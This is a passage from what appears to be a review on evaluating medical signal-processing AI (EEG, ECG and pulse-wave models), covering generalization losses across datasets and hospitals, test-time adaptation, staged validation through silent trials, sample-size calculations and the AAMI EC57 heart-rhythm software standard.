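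Larger tests on fingertip pulse waves measure the loss. In *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (2025), Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff trained several networks on PulseDB, a collection of hospital monitoring data.

| Test | Average systolic error | Average diastolic error |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, people also in the training data | 9.4 mmHg | 6.0 mmHg |
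| Same collection, new people | 14.0 mmHg | 8.5 mmHg |
| Other collections, new people | 15.0–25.1 mmHg | 7.0–10.4 mmHg |

Testing on people who were not in the training data raised the systolic error by about half. Testing on a different collection as well raised it slightly more in the best case and by a further 80% in the worst. Moulaeifard and colleagues found that the error depended a lot on how similar the blood pressures in the two collections were. They reduced it somewhat by giving more weight to training examples with pressures common in the target collection, a correction for prevalence like the one for rare heartbeats.

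### Do models pretrained on large archives lose less?

A model trained on recordings from many hospitals should perform better at a new one. This is the idea behind foundation models, large networks that first learn from a large unlabeled archive, for instance by filling in hidden stretches of signal. Researchers then add a classifier for each medical task. Often they freeze the network and train only a linear layer on top, called a linear probe, which tests what the network learned from the archive. The alternative, fine-tuning, continues to train the whole network on the new task.

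*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 42 EEG datasets with about 260,000 hours of recordings. It tested seizure detection on seven datasets. The score was the share of seizures found, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 an hour on a logarithmic scale, so a perfect detector scores 1. The study fitted each probe twice, once with labelled patients from the target dataset and once using only the other six datasets.

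| Model | What it learned from first | Probe trained on the target dataset | Probe trained on the other six | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLM | EEG | 0.553 | 0.362 | 65% |
| REVE | EEG | 0.549 | 0.302 | 55% |
| SeizureTransformer | EEG with marked seizures | 0.519 | 0.342 | 66% |
| Moirai-L | Other time series | 0.474 | 0.275 | 58% |
| CBraMod design, random weights | Nothing | 0.440 | 0.334 | 76% |
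| Chronos-B | Other time series | 0.431 | 0.295 | 68% |

The network with random weights lost the least performance. REVE was almost the best model when it had labels from the target dataset, but without them it scored below the random network. No model tested on an unfamiliar dataset reached the 0.440 that the random network achieved with labels from the target dataset. For seizure detection, then, labelled recordings from the target hospital helped more than a large archive of EEG from elsewhere.

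Neither the rarity of seizures nor a badly chosen threshold can explain much of these losses, because the measure uses false alarms per hour instead of precision and covers a wide range of thresholds. The remaining explanations are differences in the signals, the patients and the experts' marking of seizures. The measure is also lenient, because two-thirds of its logarithmic range lies above one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day.

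Losses depended heavily on the patients. The Helsinki recordings come from newborns, and no model scored above 0.25 on them after training on the other datasets. NeuroLM's score there fell from 0.493 to 0.078. On Epilepsiae, a European hospital collection, NeuroLM did slightly better when trained on the other datasets (0.581 against 0.551), and on SeizeIT1 it kept 84% of its score. The SeizeIT1 result is weaker evidence of transfer because the training data still included SeizeIT2, which comes from the same hospital in Leuven and its partners. Only 3 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset improved.

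Results were similar for sleep staging, in which models classify each part of the night as waking, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. Cohen's kappa measures how well they agree with experts beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The best model's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across 15 datasets when the probe had local labels. Without those labels, kappa fell by 0.35 for REVE and 0.31 for NeuroLM. It fell least for models already trained on labelled sleep recordings.

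Kontras and colleagues also compared groups within the sleep datasets. The models' performance varied considerably between recording sites, but patients with disorders were not consistently harder to score than healthy people. For this task, the equipment and recording protocol seem to matter more than the illness. In datasets scored by several experts, the models agreed better with the experts' consensus than with any one expert. The researchers attribute this to consensus labels leaving out ambiguous stretches. A hospital that compares a model with a single technician's scoring should therefore expect lower agreement than on a benchmark with consensus labels, even if the model works equally well.

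Diagnostic scores also depend on the comparison group. Models could recognise obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, when the other recordings came from healthy people. They did worse when the comparison group included people who snored or had mood disorders, a group that resembles the people referred to a sleep clinic.

The old Bonn clips, however, hardly distinguish these models. Eleven models separated seizure clips from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99, and the network with random weights reached 0.927. A pretrained model's Bonn score therefore gives almost no information about its value on a ward.

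### Simple models as a yardstick

Much older methods also compete with pretrained models. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared three pretrained networks with two simple classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and a support vector machine. Both classifiers draw a boundary between classes using features that researchers chose in advance, such as the power in each frequency band. All tests used people who were not in the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy for the best model of each type.

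| Task | Test recordings | Best simple classifier | Best pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | 276 | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Epilepsy | 389 | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's disease, dataset absent from training | 39 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Mild brain injury | 28 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 13 | 0.679 | 0.545 |

The pretrained networks did clearly better than the simple models on the two large tasks and worse on the two smallest. The schizophrenia test had only 13 recordings, so one recording shifts balanced accuracy by 7 or 8 points and the result could easily be chance. Kastrati and colleagues conclude that simple models often remain competitive when clinical conditions change. But only the Parkinson's test used a dataset absent from training, where the gap of 0.019 corresponds to one patient's recording out of 39.

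Accuracy held up in that test. Neuro-GPT, a pretrained network, scored 0.687 on the full range of Parkinson's test recordings and 0.673 on the unfamiliar dataset, while linear discriminant analysis scored 0.658 and 0.654. None of these scores is high enough for a diagnosis, and when a model has learned little from one hospital's recordings, its accuracy has little room to fall at another.

The pretrained networks failed at sleep staging. The best scored 0.192, compared with 0.167 for guessing and 0.671 for a simple classifier. The cause is probably the electrodes. Two of the networks, BENDR and Neuro-GPT, expect a fixed set of channels that the sleep recordings did not contain, so the researchers connected the available channels to arbitrary inputs. Kontras and colleagues matched channels to each model more closely and obtained useful sleep staging from pretrained networks. A change of electrode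 layout can therefore reduce a model to near-chance performance, and connecting the right channels to the right inputs may be enough to fix it.

*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more support for large archives. It ranked ten pretrained networks on tasks from 54 datasets, almost always testing on new people from the same dataset. Networks trained on more datasets ranked higher, while hours of training data and numbers of people were less closely related to rank. This suggests that variety helps more than volume, but it is only a correlation across ten networks, and those with more varied training data also tended to be newer.

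Even so, only five of the ten frozen networks ranked above EEGConformer, a smaller network trained directly on each task. After fine-tuning, seven did. Training on an archive thus seems to help mostly when the network can continue learning from labelled examples of the task, which a hospital without labels cannot provide. Lu and colleagues also switched off random channels to imitate failed electrodes. Most networks performed almost at chance when 60% or more of the channels were missing. One network, BIOT, remained stable with up to 40% missing.

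### Adapting a model without new labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in service, using the unlabelled recordings a hospital already has from its own patients. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tried three such methods from other fields.

The simplest, Tent, makes the model more certain. It measures the uncertainty of an answer by its entropy,

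*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* that the model gives to the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. Tent adjusts a few of the network's scaling parameters to lower the average entropy on each new batch. If the model leans the right way, its answers become clearer. If it leans the wrong way, it becomes confidently wrong, and no label is there to stop it.

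SHOT also lowers the entropy, but it adjusts the network's whole feature extractor and adds two terms. One trains the model on its own best guesses. The other rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes, to keep the model from giving every recording the same answer. An even spread is a poor goal for seizure detection, because when one clip in 344 contains a seizure, the term pushes the model towards labelling half the clips as seizures.

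T3A adapts a model without changing the weights inside the network. For each class, it averages the internal features of the new clips that the model classifies most confidently, then compares later clips with these averages. The average for seizures gradually comes to represent a typical seizure at this hospital.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets. The hardest case was sleep staging from ear electrodes with models trained on scalp recordings. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged model.

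| Pretrained model | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Tent and SHOT reduced performance or made no difference, here and in most of the other tests. T3A was the safest, but its gains were smaller on measures other than balanced accuracy. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, rose clearly only for CBraMod and fell for two of the four models. T3A probably identified more of the rare sleep stages but fewer of the common ones, a change that raises balanced accuracy.

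The adaptation method T3A achieved its largest gain, 18.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy, with REVE-Base on the CHB-MIT seizure recordings. The model's AUROC did not rise by a comparable amount. If the model ranked the clips about as well as before, T3A mostly changed its alarm threshold. That is useful, but a hospital could do the same with a few dozen marked seizures.

The benchmark probably understates the difficulty of moving a classifier to a new hospital. For every dataset, the researchers trained the classifier on labelled patients from that dataset, then adapted it to the remaining patients. They did this even for CHB-MIT, which counted as unfamiliar because most of the networks had not been pretrained on it. Tent and SHOT usually failed even under these easier conditions.

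Adaptation is more dependable with some labelled data, as Moor and colleagues found for sepsis. Vavaroutas and colleagues propose a way to decide how much of a pretrained ECG model to retrain on a small labelled set. They reduce each recording to a single number, measure the distance between the old and new distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and retrain fewer layers when the distance is larger. For a ten-layer network, their formula with a decay factor of 1 gives about nine layers to retrain at a distance of 0.1 and between five and six at 0.5.

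This protects a small dataset from overfitting, but it also leaves the model least able to adapt when the new signals differ most. Compressing each ECG to one number may also hide the changes in wave shape that reduced performance most in the leave-one-dataset-out tests. The method's accuracy was up to 7% higher than the alternatives', and its precision up to 12.9% higher. Those are best cases, and a hospital would need to set aside some of its labelled recordings to check whether it gets similar gains.

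## Which evaluation would reveal the gap before clinical use?

Developers can find most of these losses before any patient depends on a system by running it, unchanged, through a series of increasingly realistic tests. Starting with the cheapest tests lets them repair a system that fails early before paying for the expensive ones.

| Test | What the system processes | Problems the test can expose |
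|---|---|---|
| Curated clips | Clean clips from new patients | Patient overlap; tuning on the test data |
| Discarded clips | Clips from the same patients that the curators rejected | Noise; doubtful cases; rejection linked to the disease |
| Whole recordings | Continuous signal, with the condition at its natural prevalence | False alarms; errors at the edges of events |
| Second hospital | The first three tests again, with other patients and equipment | Differences in signals, patients and labelling |
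| Silent trial | Live data, with the output hidden from clinicians | Late or missing data; wrong file formats; recent changes in patients |

Vrdoljak and Racz (2026), in *Multi-Tier Validation of a Single-Lead Wearable ECG Signal-Processing Pipeline*, used a similar design for a wrist-worn ECG device. They ran one fixed pipeline on 31 healthy volunteers, on a database of clean ECGs marked by experts, and on a more varied database chosen as a stress test. On the clean database, heart rate agreed closely with the experts' values, with a correlation above 0.95. Accuracy fell on the varied one, especially for the QT interval, the time the lower chambers take to contract and recover. But the databases differ in patients, equipment and annotators, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Changing as little as possible from one test to the next would make the cause easier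 to identify.

### Freezing the system

Before the first test, the developers freeze everything between the sensor and the alarm: the filters, the file conversion, the model's weights, the signal-quality gate, the alarm threshold and the rule that joins neighbouring clips into events. They can package it all as one program and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. If they later modify the system, they need new test patients.

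File conversion should be frozen too, because a change in file format can sharply reduce a model's performance. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. On new patients the AUROC was 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before analysis, the AUROC rose to 0.85. An ECG exported in different units could cause the same kind of failure.

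The alarm threshold should also be fixed before the evaluation, because choosing it on the test babies can inflate the results. Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, tested a seizure detector at nine thresholds on unedited EEG from 70 babies in Cork and London. A threshold of 0.4 gave the best second-by-second agreement with the expert, but 0.8 was best for telling babies with seizures from babies without, classifying 61 of the 70 correctly. That figure is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers picked the threshold on the same babies. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, set the threshold at 0.5 before testing the detector in a randomised trial.

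### Running the five tests

If the score on curated clips from new patients is well below the published score, cleaning cannot explain the drop, because both sets were cleaned the same way. Patient overlap or tuning on the test set is a more likely explanation.

The discarded-clip test depends on curators keeping the clips they reject and recording a reason for each rejection. Experts then label as many of these clips as they can. Scoring clips rejected for noise separately from those rejected as doubtful shows which problem reduces the system's performance more. If no expert can read a clip, the system is right to withhold a diagnosis, but the clip still counts as unanswered.

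Whole recordings are difficult to evaluate because they contain so much signal to label. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) partly solved this problem in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, when they tested DeepRhythmAI, a program that analyses ECGs from a portable monitor. They ran the program on every recording, from start to finish, for a random sample of 14,606 patients monitored by US clinics, a total of 211,010 days. A script then searched the recordings in random order for stretches that the program or the original technicians had marked as an arrhythmia, however noisy the signal. Panels of three doctors labelled 5,235 strips of 34 seconds each.

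No panel reviewed the arrhythmias that both the program and the technicians missed, so the measured sensitivities, 98.6% for the program and 80.3% for the technicians, are upper limits. If the program and the technicians missed arrhythmias independently, both would have missed only about 0.35% of them. But noise that makes the program miss an arrhythmia will often make a technician miss it too, so the true share could be much larger.

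The developers should repeat the earlier tests at the second hospital because noise may do more harm on one device than on another. They should also have experts from both hospitals label a common sample of recordings. If the two groups disagree with each other as often as the system disagrees with the second hospital's experts, the system's lower score there may reflect different labelling habits. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, treat scores that lack a rigorous external test as "upper bounds under idealized conditions".

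In a silent trial, the system processes patients' data in real time, but the clinicians treating those patients do not see the output. This protects the patients from untested advice and prevents the system's alarms from changing the outcomes used to judge them. If staff saw an alarm and treated a patient whose blood pressure was about to drop, the drop might never happen, and the alarm would then count as false.

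A silent trial should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording missing data, delays, performance in subgroups and how often patients fall outside the groups the model supports. It also lists calibration, meaning whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk go on to have the event.

Prevalence in clinical use can also differ from prevalence in the archive. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run of a chest X-ray model on 375 examinations in May and June 2020. The patient later deteriorated after 10.1% of these examinations, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test set. The lower prevalence alone would reduce the model's precision.

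### An invented example of splitting the drop

The numbers in this example are invented. A chest patch records ECG in one-minute clips, and a frozen system flags clips with atrial fibrillation. The curators kept 80% of the clips and balanced the test set. Sensitivity is 96% and specificity 98% on the clips they kept, compared with 66% and 83% on the clips they discarded. Sensitivity over all clips is therefore 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%, and specificity is 95%.

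In whole recordings, 5% of clips show the arrhythmia, and for simplicity nothing else changes in that test. At the second hospital, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 92%. In the silent trial there, connection failures keep 5% of clips from reaching the system. Sensitivity falls to 76%, while specificity rises slightly because missing clips cannot raise false alarms.

| Test | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 score | Drop in F1 |
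|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated clips | 50% | 96% | 98% | 98.0% | 0.97 | – |
| Discarded clips added | 50% | 90% | 95% | 94.7% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Whole recordings | 5% | 90% | 95% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Second hospital | 5% | 80% | 92% | 34.5% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Silent trial | 5% | 76% | 92.4% | 34.5% | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The F1 score falls by 0.50 in total. From the table, the developers would attribute 0.29 of this to prevalence and only 0.05 to the discarded clips. Suppose they had instead changed the prevalence first and then added the discarded clips. On curated clips at 5% prevalence, precision is 71.6% and the F1 score is 0.82, so prevalence accounts for a drop of 0.15. Adding the discarded clips then lowers the score to 0.63, a further drop of 0.19. The drop attributed to the discarded clips is now about four times as large, although the system and the recordings are the same.

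The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Adding the discarded clips raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. In a balanced test set, every 100 cases come with 100 non-cases, so the change adds 3 false alarms. At 5% prevalence, every 100 cases come with 1,900 non-cases, and the same change adds 57. Some of the damage occurs only when both causes are present, and the calculation assigns it to whichever cause is added second. For the same system, one paper could therefore report a small effect of cleaning and another a large one, and both could be correct.

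Averaging over the possible orders gives a neutral split, here 0.12 for the discarded clips and 0.22 for prevalence. With four causes there are 24 orders, and the developers need a score for every combination of causes, including curated clips at the second hospital. This is another reason to repeat the early tests there.

It is simpler to report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at every step and calculate the effect of prevalence afterwards. This removes the problem for prevalence but not for every pair of causes. If the second hospital's device performs poorly during movement, the effects of noise and the change of device will still compound each other, even in the sensitivity figures.

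### How many patients the tests need

If a system detects a share *p* of *n* independent events, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the developers need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138,

or about 140 events, each from a different patient. Seizures and arrhythmias usually come several to a patient, and a system that misses one of a patient's seizures is likely to miss the next. The required number of events then grows by a factor called the design effect,

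1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of events per patient. The correlation ρ is 0 if events from one patient are no more alike than events from different patients, and 1 if the system always finds either all of a patient's events or none. The table assumes ρ = 0.3.

| Events per patient | Events needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 139 |
| 4 | 263 | 66 |
| 10 | 512 | 52 |
| 59 | 2,545 | 44 |

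Longer recordings from the same people soon stop helping. However many events each patient contributes, the study needs at least 138 × ρ patients, which is 42 when ρ = 0.3. Mathieson and colleagues' data included 2,061 seizures from only 35 babies, an average of 59 each. At the same ρ, those seizures contain about as much information as 112 independent ones.

Pavel and colleagues' trial provides a real example of a design effect. With the detector's help, staff recognised 177 of the 268 hours that contained a seizure, or 66.0%. If the hours were independent, the confidence interval would be about 60% to 72%. Pavel and colleagues accounted for several hours coming from the same baby, and their interval was twice as wide, at 53.8% to 77.3%. The 268 hours therefore gave about as much precision as 60 independent hours would.

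The developers also have to monitor many people who turn out not to have the condition. Pavel and colleagues planned for 166 babies, expecting 40% to have seizures. Halfway through recruitment only 25% had, so they raised the target to 264. Finding 140 cases of a condition that affects 1% of the people tested requires monitoring about 14,000 people.

### What the results should include

Developers should report coverage separately for people with and without the disease, and sensitivity both among readable recordings and among all patients with the disease. Vrdoljak and Racz excluded recordings in which their software found fewer than two heartbeats. That rule removes little from a set of short, mostly clean recordings, but it could remove much of a day's recording from someone who is walking.

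Clinicians need to know the number of false alarms per patient-day, because it determines their workload. Johnson and colleagues report a typical rate of 12 false alarms for serious arrhythmias per 1,000 patient-days for DeepRhythmAI and 5 for technicians. At an average of 14 days per patient, that is one false alarm in every 6 recordings for the program and one in 14 for the technicians. These rates leave out alarms that named the wrong serious arrhythmia. The program's precision was 71% across all serious arrhythmias but 27% for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm from the lower chambers, compared with 68% for the technicians. A program can therefore have a low false-alarm rate even when most of its alarms for one diagnosis are wrong.

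Averages can also hide patients for whom the system hardly works. In Mathieson and colleagues' test, the median AUROC across the babies with seizures was 0.945, but the lowest was 0.684. Two babies had especially many false detections because their breathing and pulse caused rhythmic artefacts in the EEG. But chance can also produce some bad results. A detector with a 75% chance of finding any given seizure will, on average, miss both seizures in one of every 16 patients who have two. Developers should therefore decide beforehand how to define the worst-served group, for example as the lowest-scoring tenth of patients with at least five events.

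Each figure should come with a confidence interval calculated by bootstrapping over patients. A program draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set contains. It keeps all the recordings of each patient it draws, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing clips instead of patients would make the interval too narrow, as with the seizure hours.

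Cabitza and colleagues also recommend reporting net benefit, which combines true and false alarms according to how many false alarms clinicians would accept for each true one. For *N* clips,

net benefit = (true alarms − *w* × false alarms) / *N*,

where *w* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a true one. On whole recordings, the invented chest-patch system raises 45 true and 47.5 false alarms per 1,000 clips. If clinicians accept nine false alarms for each true one, *w* is 1/9 and the net benefit equals 39.7 true alarms per 1,000 clips. If they accept only one, *w* is 1 and the net benefit is −2.5, worse than having no system. Neither accuracy nor AUROC includes this trade-off.

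### Averaging AUROC over many ECG diagnoses

Twelve-lead ECG models must often detect dozens of diagnoses. Researchers usually summarise their results as macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each diagnosis. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this average is too unstable to rank models. Of the 28 papers on pretrained ECG models that they surveyed, 89% used macro-AUROC as the main result, 36% gave no results for single diagnoses, and 43% gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

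Rare labels cause the trouble. In the usual PTB-XL test set, 13 labels have fewer than ten positive recordings. Berger and colleagues fitted linear probes to several pretrained networks for the 19 PTB-XL labels that describe wave shape. The table compares MERL with D-BETA, a later network that also learned from ECGs paired with written reports. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | Positive test recordings | MERL, AUROC | D-BETA, AUROC |
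|---|---|---|---|
| Premature complexes | 1 | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |
| Non-specific ST elevation | 3 | 0.93 (0.84–0.99) | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) |
| T-wave abnormality | 3 | 0.87 (0.79–0.97) | 0.66 (0.49–0.91) |
| Average of all 19 labels | – | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) |
| Average without the four rarest | – | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) |

MERL has a slightly higher average score than D-BETA across all 19 labels, but D-BETA is ahead once the four labels with fewer than ten positive recordings are removed. The ST elevation label alone can account for this reversal. The two networks differ by 0.41 on that label, which is based on only three recordings. This difference moves the average by 0.41/19, or about 0.02, which is more than the gap between the two overall scores.

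The confidence intervals for the rarest labels can also be misleading. D-BETA's interval for premature complexes is only 0.02 wide, although it depends on one positive recording. Resampling the test set can repeat that recording but cannot add a different one, so the interval reflects only variation among the negative recordings.

As in the noise tests, average precision separates the models more clearly than AUROC does. For complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex, a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.994 and an average precision of 0.855, while MERL reached 0.999 and 0.938. Another pretrained network, CLOCS, had an AUROC of 0.982 but an average precision of 0.642, well below the random network's.

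Berger and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and average precision for each diagnosis, comparing models on the same resampled test sets, including a network with random weights as a baseline, and excluding labels with too few positive recordings. Excluding a label makes the average more stable but leaves the model's performance on that condition unknown, so a developer who wants to offer that diagnosis still has to collect more cases.

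### What silent and live tests have changed

Kwong and colleagues used their silent trial to repair the kidney model, retrained it with the new data, and then ran a second silent trial on 202 more patients, where its AUROC was 0.91. They needed the second trial because they had found the file-format fix using the first trial's patients, so that trial's AUROC of 0.85 was no longer an independent result.

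Other silent trials also used clinical records rather than physiological signals. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at a London children's hospital, where researchers tested a length-of-stay model on 1,052 heart-service admissions over six months. They grouped the results by month, which would reveal a gradual decline that a single average could miss. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. It scored lower in a three-month silent run than in retrospective tests, which the researchers attribute to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

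Testing of the newborn seizure detector went further, from archived EEG to a randomised trial in eight hospitals. Staff in one group saw the detector's output beside the EEG, and staff in the other had the EEG alone. The detector helped staff recognise more of the hours that contained a seizure (66.0% against 45.3%), but not more of the babies who had seizures. They identified 81.3% of these babies with it and 89.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Pavel and colleagues suggest that the benefit might be greater in hospitals with less EEG expertise than those in the trial. A silent trial could not have measured either effect, because staff would not have seen the output.

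Some live tests avoid randomising individual patients. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) describes a single-centre study that compared alternating days to see how software for detecting heart attacks affected care. This design is simple to run, and a gradual change in the patients affects both kinds of day about equally. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, instead compared the 12 months before and after several Scottish centres switched on software that filters false alerts from implanted heart monitors. This comparison can measure the drop in alerts to staff, but other changes over the two years are more likely to distort the result. Someone also has to review the suppressed alerts to measure how many real events the filter removes.

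Researchers still run silent trials in very different ways. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no standard method, and it cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance. For now, developers should publish their plan for a silent trial before it starts, including its length and the result that would count as failure.

### Is the full series worth the effort?

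Cost is the most obvious objection, mainly to the tests at the end of the series. *AI as an intervention* describes randomised trials as expensive and recommends running silent trials first to learn how a model behaves. A silent trial still needs engineers, a live data connection and ethical approval. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, US ethics boards can typically use a faster review for such studies but must formally decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The tests on archived recordings cost much less, and the whole-recording test alone would have exposed most of the loss of precision in the invented example.

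Privacy makes it hard to collect whole recordings from many hospitals in one place. Developers can instead send the frozen program to each hospital and receive only the scores. Berger and colleagues recommend this for private ECG collections and ask the hosts to document how they chose the patients and made the labels. Without that documentation, outsiders could not tell whether a hidden test set had been heavily cleaned.

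Scarce expert time is a more serious limit. Suppose a system raises 200 alarms in 100,000 clips, and experts confirm 150 of them. To find the missed cases, the experts label 2,000 of the other 99,800 clips at random and find two. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60%. But random samples of this size could contain anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2 missed cases on average and still plausibly produce a count of two, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 29% to 93%. Labelling more of the clips that came close to the alarm threshold, and correcting for the uneven sampling, would usually narrow the range for the same amount of expert time. The experts should still label some clips with low scores, because a system that fails to recognise a type of seizure would give those seizures low scores.

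Hidden test sets also become less useful over time. Patients and equipment change, and every published score helps developers choose what to submit next. With 140 independent events, the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is 2.5 percentage points. If 20 equally good systems made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about 4.7 points better than it is. The real bias would be smaller, since systems tend to miss the same difficult cases. Organisers can limit submissions and regularly add new patients, while keeping some old ones for comparison.

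The strongest argument against strict testing is that delay also harms patients. Johnson and colleagues estimate that technicians missed a serious arrhythmia in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients and DeepRhythmAI in 3.2. If those estimates hold, the technicians missed a serious arrhythmia in about 600 more of the 14,606 patients than the program did. It would be a mistake to require near-perfect performance from the program while patients continue to rely on the technicians. The evaluation should compare the program with current care on the same recordings and count the errors of both.

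The amount of testing a system needs can also depend on what happens when it is wrong. Software that only changes the order in which a doctor reviews recordings could reasonably enter use after the second-hospital test, with close monitoring instead of the silent trial, because the doctor still sees every recording. A system that decides which recordings no human will look at should complete the whole series of tests, because nobody would notice what it missed.

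## What do standards, regulators and reporting guidelines require?

Researchers can publish a benchmark score without running any of the five tests, but a company must produce more evidence to sell a diagnostic device. For ECG software, the long-established standard test catches missed heartbeats and stretches of signal that the software rejects, but it does not prevent test patients from appearing in the training data. A manufacturer that followed the newer draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would find most of the other problems too.

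### The standard test for heart-rhythm software

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), whose committees include device makers, clinicians and FDA staff, publishes the EC57 test. Most heartbeat studies use its five beat classes. The 1998 version, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, names five databases and ties each one to the claims a manufacturer makes.

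| Database | Recordings | Claims that require it |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association | 80 of 35 minutes | Finding heartbeats; early beats from the lower chambers; ventricular fibrillation |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database | 48 of 30 minutes | All of the above; early beats from the upper chambers; atrial fibrillation |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 of 30 minutes | Finding heartbeats; early beats from any chamber; atrial fibrillation |
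| Creighton University | 35 of 8 minutes | Ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping |
| European ST-T | 90 of 2 hours | Shifts in the part of the trace just after the QRS complex, which can indicate poor blood supply |

AAMI requires the software to read each recording from start to finish without human help, because a skilled operator could correct any device's output until it was perfect. The first five minutes are for learning the patient's rhythm, and the rest counts towards the score.

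The tester then pairs the heartbeats the software detected with the experts' marks, matching two beats if their times are within 150 milliseconds of each other. An unmatched expert mark counts as a miss, and an unmatched software detection counts as false. Published scores for windows centred on expert marks do not come from this test, because the software in those studies never had to find the beats.

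If the software stops analysing during a noisy stretch, AAMI also counts every beat in that stretch as missed. For example, if a recording contains 100 early beats from the lower chambers, and the software detects 90, misses 4 and skips the stretch containing the other 6, its sensitivity is 90%. A study that left out the skipped stretch would report 95.7%. The manufacturer must also report the total time skipped and the share of beats lost in it. Any beat the software reports in a stretch that the experts marked as unreadable counts as a false detection.

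AAMI removes the six recordings with paced beats from all pooled results, because the original tapes did not preserve the pacemaker's spikes well enough for a device to recognise them. It also leaves stretches of ventricular flutter or fibrillation out of the beat-by-beat comparison, since they contain no distinct QRS complexes. The manufacturer still includes those stretches when testing whether the software detects fibrillation, so the exclusion is narrower than it appears in the summary by Silva and colleagues.

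A detector's score does not change when it labels a fusion beat or an unclassifiable beat as an early beat from the lower chambers. This rule matters little on old Holter tapes with few such beats. On the chest-patch collection that Kim used, where annotators left about a quarter of the beats unclassified, it would leave many possible false alarms uncounted.

AAMI's rule on preprocessing is weaker. A manufacturer that resamples, rescales or filters the database signals before the software reads them must describe the steps in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. This includes filters that the device does not use in normal operation, so AAMI allows test-only filters if the manufacturer discloses them.

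### What a good EC57 result leaves open

EC57 has no pass mark. AAMI explains that acceptable performance depends partly on how much time clinicians will spend checking the output. AAMI also treats the test as voluntary, although a regulator or customer may ask for the results.

AAMI lets developers decide how to divide patients between training and testing. PhysioNet warns that predicting real-world performance from these databases is risky, especially if the developers also used them to build the software. The patient-level split that researchers use on MIT-BIH only partly solves this problem, because AAMI requires results for every unpaced recording in a database. A developer who trains on 22 of the 44 unpaced recordings can test fairly on only the other 22, which is half of the required test. To run the complete test on new patients, the developer must train on other data.

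The noise test's 12 recordings are copies of two MIT-BIH recordings with different amounts of noise added, so they represent only two patients. AAMI acknowledges that its databases lack a representative sample of the artefacts that occur in clinical recordings, and calls the results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings".

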